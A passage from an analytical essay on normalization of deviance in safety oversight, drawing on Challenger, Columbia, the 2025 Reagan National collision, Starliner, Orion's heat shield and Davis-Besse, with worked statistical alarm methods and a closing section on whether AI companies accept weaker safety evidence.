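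Two memos from July 1985 show that people had recognized the danger in the joint. Richard Cook, a budget analyst new to NASA headquarters, wrote on 23 July that the seals were compromising flight safety and that a failure during launch would be catastrophic. He was passing on what headquarters engineers had told him. Eight days later, Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president who would change his mind on the eve of the launch. Boisjoly warned that if a field joint behaved like the nozzle joint that had just failed to seal, it would be a toss-up whether it held, and lives could be lost. He asked for a team dedicated to the problem but did not ask NASA to stop flying.

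Before Columbia, the warnings were either general or slightly off target. After Challenger, Boisjoly wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that NASA and Thiokol had not adequately rethought their approach to risk. In 2000, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team gave an equally general warning about past success. Both warnings were right, but neither was specific enough to show a manager which part to worry about.

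The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell came closer. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), she recalls that NASA invited her in 1988 to study some of the Shuttle's subsystems. She chose the heat-resistant tiles because the head of mission safety and some of the astronauts were worried about them. In 1990, she and Paul Fischbeck gave NASA a risk model that included debris hitting the tiles as one possible cause of losing an orbiter. Debris also led to the loss of Columbia, but it made a hole in the carbon-carbon front edge of the wing, not in the tiles.

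The largest body of warnings preceded the collision of an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The helicopter's route along the Potomac limited it to 200 feet, but the collision occurred at 278 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and counted earlier encounters. KBIA (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024 the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told reporters that there "clearly were indicators," according to FlightGlobal.

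The signs existed in all three cases, but they varied greatly in how much someone could have learned from them without knowing the outcome.

### Telling a warning from ordinary trouble

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) is the best-known attempt to show that the pre-launch data were sufficient. They fitted a curve relating temperature to O-ring damage on the earlier flights. At 31°F, the launch temperature they used, they estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint, which waiting for 60°F would have cut to about 2 percent. The University of Waterloo reprints their introduction to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data, as the participants in the eve-of-launch conference did.

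The 13 percent estimate is uncertain because it required extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, which was at 53°F. A differently shaped curve would have given a different estimate.

A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Seven of the 24 earlier flights had heat damage in a field joint, and these included all four of the coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be

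(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033, or about 1 in 300.

Anyone at Thiokol could have done this calculation on paper that evening. The figure overstates the evidence a little, because the coldest of those flights made the engineers suspect temperature in the first place. Without that flight, the chance is (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 90. That is a good reason to wait for a warmer day, though it would not prove that cold damaged the seals.

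A skeptic can reply that the analysts already knew which question to ask. Engineers could have compared the damage with the putty, the leak-test pressure, the age of the parts and much else. If they had checked 20 possible causes for each of 100 troublesome parts, six or seven of the 2,000 comparisons would have produced a 1-in-300 pattern by luck alone. The link with temperature would then have been one suspicious pattern among several.

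This objection is weak for temperature, because Thiokol's engineers had raised the question a year earlier and had a physical explanation. Nobody needed to search 2,000 comparisons to find it.

The objection applies more strongly to the probability estimates. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, told IEEE Spectrum, "Statistics don't count for anything." The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, a National Research Council panel, applied trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment to the pre-Challenger O-rings, but it published the example in 1988, after the accident. NASA could have asked for such an analysis earlier, and it is fair to criticize the agency for not doing so, but that is different from saying that managers overlooked an estimate they already had.

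A more general difficulty is that nearly everything known about normalization of deviance comes from disasters. Most of the Shuttle's anomalies never destroyed anything. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 parts behaved in ways their designers had not intended, and that two of them could have destroyed a vehicle. An overseer who treated every accepted anomaly as a warning of disaster would have been wrong 498 times.

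A better warning sign would be a failed prediction, such as the O-ring that eroded to nearly twice its calculated limit in 1985. If 90 percent of dangerous parts and 10 percent of harmless ones showed this sign, the overseer would flag about 52 parts, and fewer than two would be dangerous. If only 1 percent of harmless parts showed it, the overseer would flag about seven, and roughly one in four would be dangerous. The sign's usefulness depends on how often harmless parts show it, which accident investigators cannot determine because they do not investigate parts that work.

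The collision data are easier to read because they consist of counts. The average of 13 close-proximity events a day is less alarming than it sounds, because helicopters were flying an approved route beside a busy airport and some closeness was unavoidable. The 85 very close encounters, about two a month, are more informative. None had ended in a collision, but by the same formula that applies to safe Shuttle flights, 85 harmless encounters cannot rule out a collision risk of 1 in 29 per encounter, which would mean about one collision a year.

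The NTSB may have chosen its cutoffs of 1,500 and 200 feet with the accident in mind, but an overseer would not have needed those exact numbers to notice the slide, because keeping aircraft apart is the whole purpose of the system. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Board's finding that a vast majority of the events reported from 2011 to 2024 happened on approach to landing, which also suggests a specific place to look.

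People could therefore have recognized the danger of a cold launch and of the helicopter route. The case is weaker for foam, because the tile study addressed a different part of the orbiter and the program had incomplete images. Not every accepted departure from a standard should have stood out.

### Who could have put the signs together

The person at the top often could not have recognized the slide, as Moore's case shows. Mulloy, however, knew the joint's history, had the authority to impose a launch constraint, and heard the engineers' argument about the cold. He or Thiokol's managers could have asked someone to add the undamaged flights to the chart.

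At Reagan National, the FAA had nearly all the relevant information and authority. It designated the helicopter routes, collected data on encounters and could close a route. The NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the data and repeated warnings had shown the risk of a collision increasing. Structural secrecy is a weak excuse here. Even if separate FAA offices held the data and the route charts, the agency could obtain the evidence itself and did not depend on a contractor's summary.

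This part of the claim is therefore a reasonable criticism of Mulloy and the FAA, but a poor one of Moore.

### What acting would have cost

If NASA had stopped flying whenever a part performed unexpectedly, it would hardly have flown at all. Paté-Cornell's chapter presents a method for choosing how strong a signal must be to trigger a warning. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms.

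By Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's estimates, waiting for 60°F would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 11 percentage points. On a simple comparison of cost and expected loss, the delay was worthwhile unless it cost more than a tenth as much as losing an orbiter and seven people. Even if they overestimated the danger tenfold, a delay of a few days would probably have been worthwhile.

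The same is true of other modest measures. Columbia's managers could have let the Defense Department photograph the wing. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB (2025) asked the FAA to prohibit helicopter operations near the airport only when runways 15 and 33 were in use, and to designate another route for those times. It called the existing arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety." A ban imposed a year earlier would have been just as narrow.

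Larger measures are harder to defend. Grounding the fleet for each of the 52 parts in the illustration would have ended the Shuttle program, but asking for a complete chart of each part's history would have taken a few engineers some weeks. It is therefore practical for overseers to take such warnings seriously if they respond by collecting evidence rather than by stopping work.

### Starliner in 2024

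In some later NASA decisions, people explicitly invoked the lesson of the Shuttle accidents before anyone knew the outcome. These cases are free of hindsight, and investigators did not select them because a crew died.

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. On 5 June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on its first crewed flight, expecting to be away for eight to ten days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Four of the thrusters recovered, and the capsule docked. By August, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), Boeing's managers were convinced that the two could safely return in the capsule.

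NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. NASA (2024) explained that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Those who wanted to fly the crew home in it had to show that it was safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had been expected to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Administrator Bill Nelson said that Challenger and Columbia had affected the decision, according to *How 2 fatal shuttle disasters weighed on NASA's decision* by Andrew Jones.

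Starliner landed safely in September 2024, although one thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent and a redundant one took over. The Space Review wrote at the time that none of the new problems would have prevented the astronauts from returning safely. NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, described the thruster failure as much more serious. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, losing the one remaining thruster for that direction of control "would have resulted in a loss of crew."

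A crew would have survived that particular landing, but with no margin left. One safe landing is weak evidence of whether NASA was right to keep the crew off. The better argument for NASA's decision is that its experts could not agree in August on why the thrusters had failed.

The same report shows that NASA had not recognized the slide before the launch. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, Nelson's successor, said the investigators of those flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause, or had accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly." NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. In the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date.

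SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) also reports that the propulsion system lacked the required backup for the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

During the summer's meetings, some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap until February 2026. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that doing so soon after docking would have made the decisions much clearer. Managers of the foam problem had likewise avoided a label that would have forced them to resolve it.

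The lesson helped after five thrusters had failed in plain view, but not in the earlier years, when the thruster problem was one accepted risk among others. NASA could also act on it fairly easily because it had another spacecraft to bring the crew home, an option Columbia's crew did not have. SpaceX flew its next capsule up with two astronauts instead of four, which left seats for Wilmore and Williams, who spent 286 days in orbit.

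The next flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on it until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Orion's heat shield

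In the case of Orion's heat shield, critics made the comparison with the Shuttle and NASA rejected it. Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon in NASA's Artemis program. After its first lunar flight, the uncrewed Artemis I, its heat shield had cracked and lost charred material in 103 places, which engineers had not expected. NASA planned to use the same design for Artemis II, with four people on board.

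NASA had investigated the cause, however. During Artemis I, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and entered again. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* explains that engineers reproduced the conditions in a test facility and found that this path let gas build up inside the shield and fracture it. NASA therefore chose a shorter, more direct entry for Artemis II. Howard Hu, who managed Orion, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the shield might lose some char, but "not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I."

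Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia, thought NASA was repeating the errors behind both Shuttle accidents. According to Maciej Cegłowski's summary of his argument, written on the eve of the Artemis II launch, NASA had built "toy models" with no basis in physics to support a conclusion it already wanted. *Fears the Artemis II heat shield may not be safe* (disassociated, 2026) quotes the summary. AccuWeather reported that Camarda was one of several former NASA employees who opposed putting a crew on the flight.

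NASA invited him to headquarters on 8 January 2026 to hear its evidence. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that he was not allowed to present his own position. A press account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* also says that Isaacman, who had reviewed the data, made his support for the flight clear at the outset, and that he hoped access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns. NASA had released its independent review of the heat shield only with heavy redactions, so outsiders could not check much of the reasoning, even if it was sound.

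Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April with its crew unharmed. After X-raying and sampling the heat shield, NASA reported nine spots of char loss, down from 103, and said that the shield had performed as predicted.

Camarda had called the decision "Russian roulette." The crew's survival is weak evidence against him, because most people who play Russian roulette once survive. The nine spots are better evidence, because NASA had predicted how the new path would affect the shield, and damage fell by more than 90 percent. NASA also made a prediction when it accepted O-ring erosion in 1984, but the joint's performance contradicted it the following year.

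One flight cannot show that the models would be right under other conditions, and the published comparison is NASA's own. But the relaxation for Artemis II was based on a tested mechanism, unlike the decision to keep flying with foam loss. Camarda identified real similarities in how managers had treated dissent, but these did not show that the heat shield would fail. Someone relying only on the resemblance to Challenger would have had the same reason to object to Orion as to Starliner.

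NASA had meanwhile decided to modify the shield for later missions, according to WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026). By contrast, it had treated damage to the foam on the Shuttle's tank as normal and kept the old design.

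## Measuring a slow decline while it happens

NASA could compare Orion's two heat shields because technicians could count the places where charred material had come off, but the town council had only ten identical letters and nothing to count. A principal needs a measure of its evidence to notice that the evidence is weakening, and a rule for deciding when that measure has dropped far enough to matter. Applying the rule by calculation is safer than relying on judgment, since Li and colleagues found that people misjudge signs of change and improve only modestly with practice.

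### One decline and three alarms

Suppose a government department relies on a contractor's monthly reports, which contain thousands of factual claims. Each month an official picks 100 claims at random and works out how many somebody outside the contractor could confirm within a week. At first, 90 percent of all the claims in the reports could be confirmed this way. Then that share starts to fall by 0.3 percentage points a month, perhaps because the contractor is replacing test records with summaries.

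When the true share is 90%, a sample of 100 is typically off by about 3 points (the standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03). The monthly decline is only 0.3 points. After a year the share has fallen 3.6 points, but one unlucky sample could show a drop that large even if the true share had not changed.

The official wants an alarm that goes off during the decline without going off constantly when nothing is wrong. A monthly result at least three standard errors worse than expected happens by chance about once in 740 months, or 62 years. The alarms below all have roughly that false alarm rate, so they can be compared fairly by how soon each goes off in a real decline.

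The most natural alarm, which compares this month with last month, is nearly useless because last month's figure has been falling too. Both samples have a 3-point error, so the difference between them has an error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, and the official would need to see a fall of 12.7 points in one month. The real decline contributes only 0.3. It raises the chance of an alarm from 0.135 percent a month to 0.17 percent, or from once in 740 months to once in 590. At this pace the share would reach zero after 300 months, about half the expected wait for an alarm.

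The official could instead compare every sample with the original 90 percent and raise the alarm below 81 percent, which is three standard errors lower. After *t* months the true share has fallen by 0.1 × *t* standard errors, so a sample triggers the alarm if it is more than 3 − 0.1 × *t* standard errors below the true share. The chance of that is 0.2 percent in the first month, 2.3 percent in the tenth and 13.6 percent in the nineteenth. Multiplying the monthly chances of no alarm gives a 53 percent chance of no alarm in the first 18 months and 46 percent in the first 19, so the median time to an alarm is 19 months. By then the true share is 84.3 percent.

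This alarm still wastes information. A run of samples at 86, 87, 85 and 86 percent is much more suspicious than one sample at 86, but none of them is below 81. A cumulative sum, a tool from factory quality control, adds up the shortfalls:

*S* (this month) = *S* (last month) + (90 − sample) ÷ 3 − 0.25, or zero if that is negative.

Dividing by 3 expresses each shortfall in standard errors. A month at 87 percent adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the total, and a month at 92 percent subtracts 0.92. The allowance of 0.25 keeps ordinary bad luck from building up. The alarm goes off when the total passes 8.

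Ignoring sampling noise, the total can be calculated by hand. The shortfalls in the first two months are 0.1 and 0.2 errors, which the allowance cancels. The third month adds 0.05, the fourth 0.15, the fifth 0.25, and so on, so the total reaches 7.2 in month 14 and 8.45 in month 15. Noise brings the alarm forward a little because it can raise the total early on but cannot push it below zero, so the median time to the alarm is about 14 months.

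The limit of 8 gives about the same rate of false alarms as the other two rules. A standard approximation for the average time between false alarms is (e^(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) ÷ 2*k*², where *k* is the allowance and *b* is the limit plus 1.17. With *k* = 0.25 and *b* = 9.17, this is about 740 months.

| Alarm | Goes off when | Time to alarm in a real decline | True share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
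| Fall since last month | Sample is 12.7 points below last month's | About once in 590 months | Zero long before |
| Fixed baseline | Sample is below 81% | Median of 19 months | 84% |
| Cumulative sum | Total shortfall passes 8 errors | 14 to 15 months | About 86% |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the baseline fixed. The cumulative sum catches the decline another four or five months sooner, which may or may not be worth the effort of explaining the method to a committee. It is slower to catch a sudden collapse. If the share dropped by 9 points overnight, the fixed limit would have an even chance of catching it in the first month, while the cumulative sum would take about three months. An official could run both and accept up to twice as many false alarms. Sampling 400 claims a month instead of 100 would halve the standard error. With the limit still three standard errors below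 the fixed baseline, the median time to detection would fall from 19 months to 11.

People often compromise by comparing each month with the average of the previous twelve. In a steady decline, that average stays about 2 percentage points above the current share. An alarm set three standard errors below the average would therefore go off only about once every 115 months. NASA's reviewers used this kind of moving baseline when they compared new O-ring erosion with erosion on recent flights.

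A fixed baseline can cause false alarms, for example when the contractor starts reporting on a new kind of work that is harder to check. The official may then have to move the baseline, but should do so only for a reason that would have been convincing before the alarm, and should keep the old baseline on the chart.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The example assumes that the checkers apply the same standard every month when they decide whether a claim is checkable. If they become more lenient by 0.3 points a month, the measured share will stay at 90 percent while the real one falls. The official can detect this by keeping a file of claims from the first year and slipping a few, unlabeled, into each new batch. If the checkers pass claims they used to fail, their standard has loosened.

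It also assumes that the official draws the sample at random. A contractor who supplied the sample could choose the claims that were easiest to confirm. Even a random sample will probably miss any particular claim. If a report has 5,000 claims and the official draws 100 each month, the most important one has a 2 percent chance of being drawn in a given month and about a 26 percent chance of being drawn at least once in 15 months. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the out-of-date description of the MCAS software was one item among a great many and would hardly have changed an average. Critical claims therefore need a separate list that somebody checks every time.

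The third assumption is that the contractor does not inflate the index. Suppose only 800 of the 1,000 claims in a report are still checkable, but the contractor adds 1,000 trivial checkable ones, such as the dates of meetings. Now 1,800 of 2,000 are checkable, and the share is back to 90 percent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a manager who knows that the department likes checkable claims will tend to supply more of them.

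Finally, a claim can be checkable and false. The index measures how much the principal could find out, so somebody still has to check some of the claims. (Two smaller approximations matter less. The sampling error would grow from 3 points to about 3.6 as the share fell to 84 percent, and an exact calculation for the 81 percent limit gives a false alarm about every 500 months instead of every 740.)

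### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge.

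*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called the corrosion of the reactor's lid the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, while the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, collected signs of a leak and NRC inspectors knew of many of them.

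| Sign | Usual level | From 1998 to early 2002 | How people treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unknown source | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Below the legal limit of 1 |
| Clogged filters on the radiation monitors | One change a month | Weekly, at times daily | A "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | Seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings by May 2001 | Routine maintenance |
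| Rust particles in the filters | None reported | Present from May 1999 | FirstEnergy would look for the source at the next refueling |

In April 2000, the NRC began rating plants by color, from green for acceptable performance through white and yellow to red. It based the ratings on inspections and on figures the owners reported, including the rate of coolant leakage. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until FirstEnergy found the hole.

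The leakage limit was fixed at 1 gallon a minute, so it did not drift, but it was nearly 17 times the plant's usual level. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had been leaking about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit and too little for an alarm set at that level to detect. If NRC had compared leakage after the repair with the plant's record from before 1998, it would have seen that leakage was at least two and a half times higher. But the measurement was crude enough to give negative readings on some days, and most of the excess probably came from other leaks. A better alarm would have been a reason to search the building, but it would not have pointed to the lid.

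The counts of cleanings and filter changes needed no statistical analysis, and they were harder to explain away after 1999. FirstEnergy had blamed much of the boric acid on a relief valve whose discharge pipe had been venting into the building since October 1998. Workers had cleaned the coolers 17 times before they restored the pipe to normal in May 1999, and they had to clean them 11 more times afterward. FirstEnergy's staff also blamed leaking flanges above the lid, and kept doing so after a 1999 inspection found none leaking.

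NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says that the branch chief who supervised the plant's inspectors noted the cooler cleanings and filter changes many times in his daily logbook over about three years. He usually raised such things at the regional office's morning meeting, though several senior managers did not remember hearing about them. The task force found that most of the symptoms revealed little individually and that nobody at NRC had put them together.

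The new rating system made this harder. From April 2000, NRC's inspection reports could discuss only problems of more than minor significance. Leakage below the limit did not qualify, so the reports stopped mentioning leaks and rust, which had appeared in five consecutive reports in 1999. NRC also discontinued its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programs, which inspectors had rarely used, and gave less scrutiny to plants it considered good performers. A good rating therefore led to fewer inspections, which made it less likely that anyone would find a reason to change the rating. Across all plants, inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The rating stayed green throughout, while FirstEnergy was losing control of its reactor and NRC had less and less evidence of the plant's condition.

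The signs were harder to read at the time than they seem in hindsight. An indicator can show that something has changed, but someone also has to know what the change might mean. Owners typically file several hundred condition reports a month at a plant, and NRC and the industry believed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. There was already reason to doubt this. Tests known to some people at NRC had shown that wet boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year, and French regulators required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refueling.

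GAO recommended that NRC develop a way to spot early signs of declining safety at a plant. NRC refused, arguing that looking into how owners ran their plants would amount to managing them. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that supervises daily work becomes partly responsible for it. But NRC could have graphed filter changes without managing the plant.

### Safeguards and their record

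Overseers can also build checks into their procedures. Six come up often, and the evidence for them is uneven. Most of it comes from accidents where a check was missing. These cases show that the check might have helped, but not how often it would help elsewhere.

An organization can track a slow decline by counting how often it sets aside the same requirement. This takes little effort, and it would have drawn attention to the Shuttle's booster joint, whose launch constraint Lawrence Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, technicians took the radiation monitor out of service each time they changed a clogged filter, and the plant formally entered a condition that its license allowed only temporarily. The NRC's task force later recommended that inspectors look for repeated entries of this kind.

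The method works only while people record the departures. The Shuttle program assigned an "action" for the foam loss on STS-112 instead of declaring it an anomaly, and Alaska Airlines rewrote its greasing interval, after which nobody needed a waiver. An overseer should therefore also count changes to the rules and categories. In 2003, NRC officials discussed broader counts with their advisory committee, including how often a problem recurred and how many temporary modifications a plant had. Committee members wanted NRC to test such indicators, but by March 2004 the agency had not responded to the committee's recommendation.

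One way to measure a slow decline is to have a reviewer who has not seen the earlier approvals compare this year's evidence with the original criterion. The best experimental evidence comes from auditing. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, asked 111 junior auditors to rate 19 risks at a client company, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some auditors received a form already filled in with last year's ratings and reasons, as many audit firms provide, and others received a blank one. Everyone could look up last year's ratings in a separate file.

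Participants with the filled-in form were worse at spotting the changed risks, as in a 2018 experiment. They were better on the unchanged risks, because leaving the old answer in place was correct. In the 2018 experiment, reminding auditors to be skeptical and not to rely on previous audits did not help.

Bonner and Majors gave half of each group a more specific instruction. They told these people that their firm wanted them to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, rather than on the exact number, and explained why this mattered. Among those who read it, the filled-in form no longer did significant harm, and the instruction did not make people change ratings that should have stayed the same.

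The paper's claim that the instruction "fully attenuates" the harm is too strong. The direct test compares the harm with and without the instruction, and the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.063), even on a one-sided test. Each group had only about 28 people, with a little over a year's experience on average. Still, the finding that a filled-in form leads people to miss changes has now appeared twice, and it fits the way EY reused memos from one Wirecard audit to the next.

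No participant was truly blind to the previous year, so the experiment supports a modest version of the safeguard, in which reviewers write down their own judgment before they open the old file. They still have to read the file afterward to see the trend. The criterion also has to cover how thorough the inspection was, or a blind reviewer could approve the footbridge in good faith from its tenth-year photographs.

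**Planting errors.** An overseer hides faults of a known kind and counts how many the checkers find. This measures the chance of detection, which the council never mentioned in its letters. Suppose an engineer secretly attaches cracked test plates beside five of the footbridge's forty welds. If technicians test all forty welds and detect nine in ten of the cracks they test, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least four of the five. If they test only ten welds at random, the chance is about 1 percent. One morning's test would almost certainly have shown the difference between the first year's inspection and the fifth's.

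Planted errors test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and checkers may learn to recognize them without getting better at finding real ones. Planting a fault in a working reactor or aircraft would be dangerous, but an overseer can plant one in the paperwork. According to GAO, a FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse photographs of rust-colored acid on the reactor's lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but said he would not have considered them significant. If NRC had tested its inspectors with similar photographs, it might have learned that they needed training.

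An organization can set limits in advance, so that it has decided what result will make it stop before it knows the result. Davis-Besse had two kinds of limit, and neither worked. The leakage limit was too far above normal leakage. The limits on risk were tight enough, but NRC did not treat them as binding.

In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at a South Carolina plant similar to Davis-Besse, NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled Davis-Besse in the spring. In September, NRC's staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and NRC drafted an order to shut it down. NRC had no rules for deciding when to order a shutdown, so it used its guidance on changes to a plant's license.

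The staff put the chance that a nozzle would fail and let coolant escape at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the reactor's core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gave a core damage risk of 1 in 18,500 a year. Under the borrowed guidance, NRC would generally reject any change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 or more, so the estimated risk was over five times the threshold. The true risk was probably higher, because the estimate left out corrosion of the lid. NRC nonetheless let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Officials told GAO that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that NRC had allowed higher risks at other plants.

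NRC also believed that it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown. It could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down for inspection, so the burden of proof had shifted to those who thought the plant was unsafe, as it did with the request for pictures of Columbia's wing. The auditors did not call the decision wrong, given what NRC knew, but they recommended a defined process with standards for judging evidence. NRC replied that it already had enough guidance. In its 28 years, it had ordered only one operating plant to close, after finding control room staff asleep. A limit does little good if the people it restrains can decide afterwards whether it applies. They are more likely to respect it if crossing it requires a less drastic step than a shutdown, such as an inspection.

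Rotating overseers brings in people who have less reason to defend old approvals. At Wirecard, KPMG's investigators asked for the bank confirmations that EY had done without. But KPMG had a wider assignment and a suspicious client, so its success does not prove that a new auditor doing an ordinary audit would have asked for them.

Rotation can also make a slow decline harder to see, because newcomers treat whatever they find as normal. An inspector who arrived at Davis-Besse in 2000 would have found workers changing filters every week or two, and would have needed old files to learn that a filter used to last a month. Staffing gaps do similar damage. The NRC's senior project engineer post for Davis-Besse was vacant for almost a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Rotation is safest when the outgoing overseer hands over a chart that starts at the original baseline.

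Bringing in occasional outside assessors while keeping the regular overseers avoids some of this trouble. When NRC let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, it required yearly independent assessments of the plant's attitude to safety for five years. FirstEnergy had by then spent about $640 million on the shutdown and repairs. In 2009, after reviewing 20 third-party assessments, NRC concluded that the company had dealt with the organizational problems. This was NRC's own judgment of a plant it had once rated green, and the plant had received unusually close attention for years, so it is hard to say how much the assessments contributed.

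Whoever overrules an objection has to record the reason in writing. John Miller apparently never got a written answer to his memos about the Shuttle's booster joint. At Davis-Besse, NRC's guidance required it to document how it reached decisions, but it kept no record of the meeting at which it agreed to the later shutdown date. It sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year later, in a four-page evaluation that did not fully explain how the plant had met the safety principles.

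The missing record left the reason for the decision in dispute. NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy money had largely driven it. NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the matter. A written reason also lets later readers compare it with new facts.

People can write empty answers, as Thiokol did when it listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem. An answer is more useful if it includes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If FirstEnergy's engineers had written in early 1999 that leaking flanges were clogging the filters, and that they would look for another source if the flanges were dry, they would have had to start looking that year.

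## Whether AI companies are accepting weaker safety evidence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order Davis-Besse to shut down, and it had inspectors stationed at the plant. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have no comparable regulator in the United States. They mostly choose their own safety thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Since late 2025, several writers have warned that these companies are normalizing deviance.

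The warning about normalization of deviance at AI companies combines two claims, that companies are approving more powerful systems on weaker evidence and that their staff have come to see this as normal. The first claim has some support, but the second has much less because many of the people involved say they are alarmed.

### The argument from three accidents

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents and look for each one at AI companies.

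| Mechanism | Accident that shows it best | Counterpart at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety staff's concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
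| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX | Companies define, conduct and enforce their own safety checks |

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators had for years handled minor anomalies informally, because they could not have kept treating each one as a possible crisis. Their workarounds went largely unreported and unanalyzed. When an unfamiliar combination of faults appeared, they could not tell what was happening inside the reactor.

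Barkett and his co-authors think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because all four mechanisms operate at once in organizations little more than a decade old. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model the way an engineer can measure how deeply gas has burned an O-ring. The knowledge needed to judge a model also comes from building one, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

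The paper's fourth mechanism fits AI poorly. The FAA handed Boeing work it had once done itself, so there was independent oversight to erode. No agency ever certified AI models in that way, so there was no such oversight to erode in AI. The paper partly recognizes this when it says that, without a mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. Companies can still depart from their own standards, which are mostly the promises and tests they have published.

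Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They concede that such a process can be fully documented only after the failure, and that "consistency is not proof." One would expect researchers to leave in protest and companies to rewrite their policies if standards were eroding, but also if companies were learning under difficult conditions. AI companies are also much more aware of the danger than NASA was at a comparable stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

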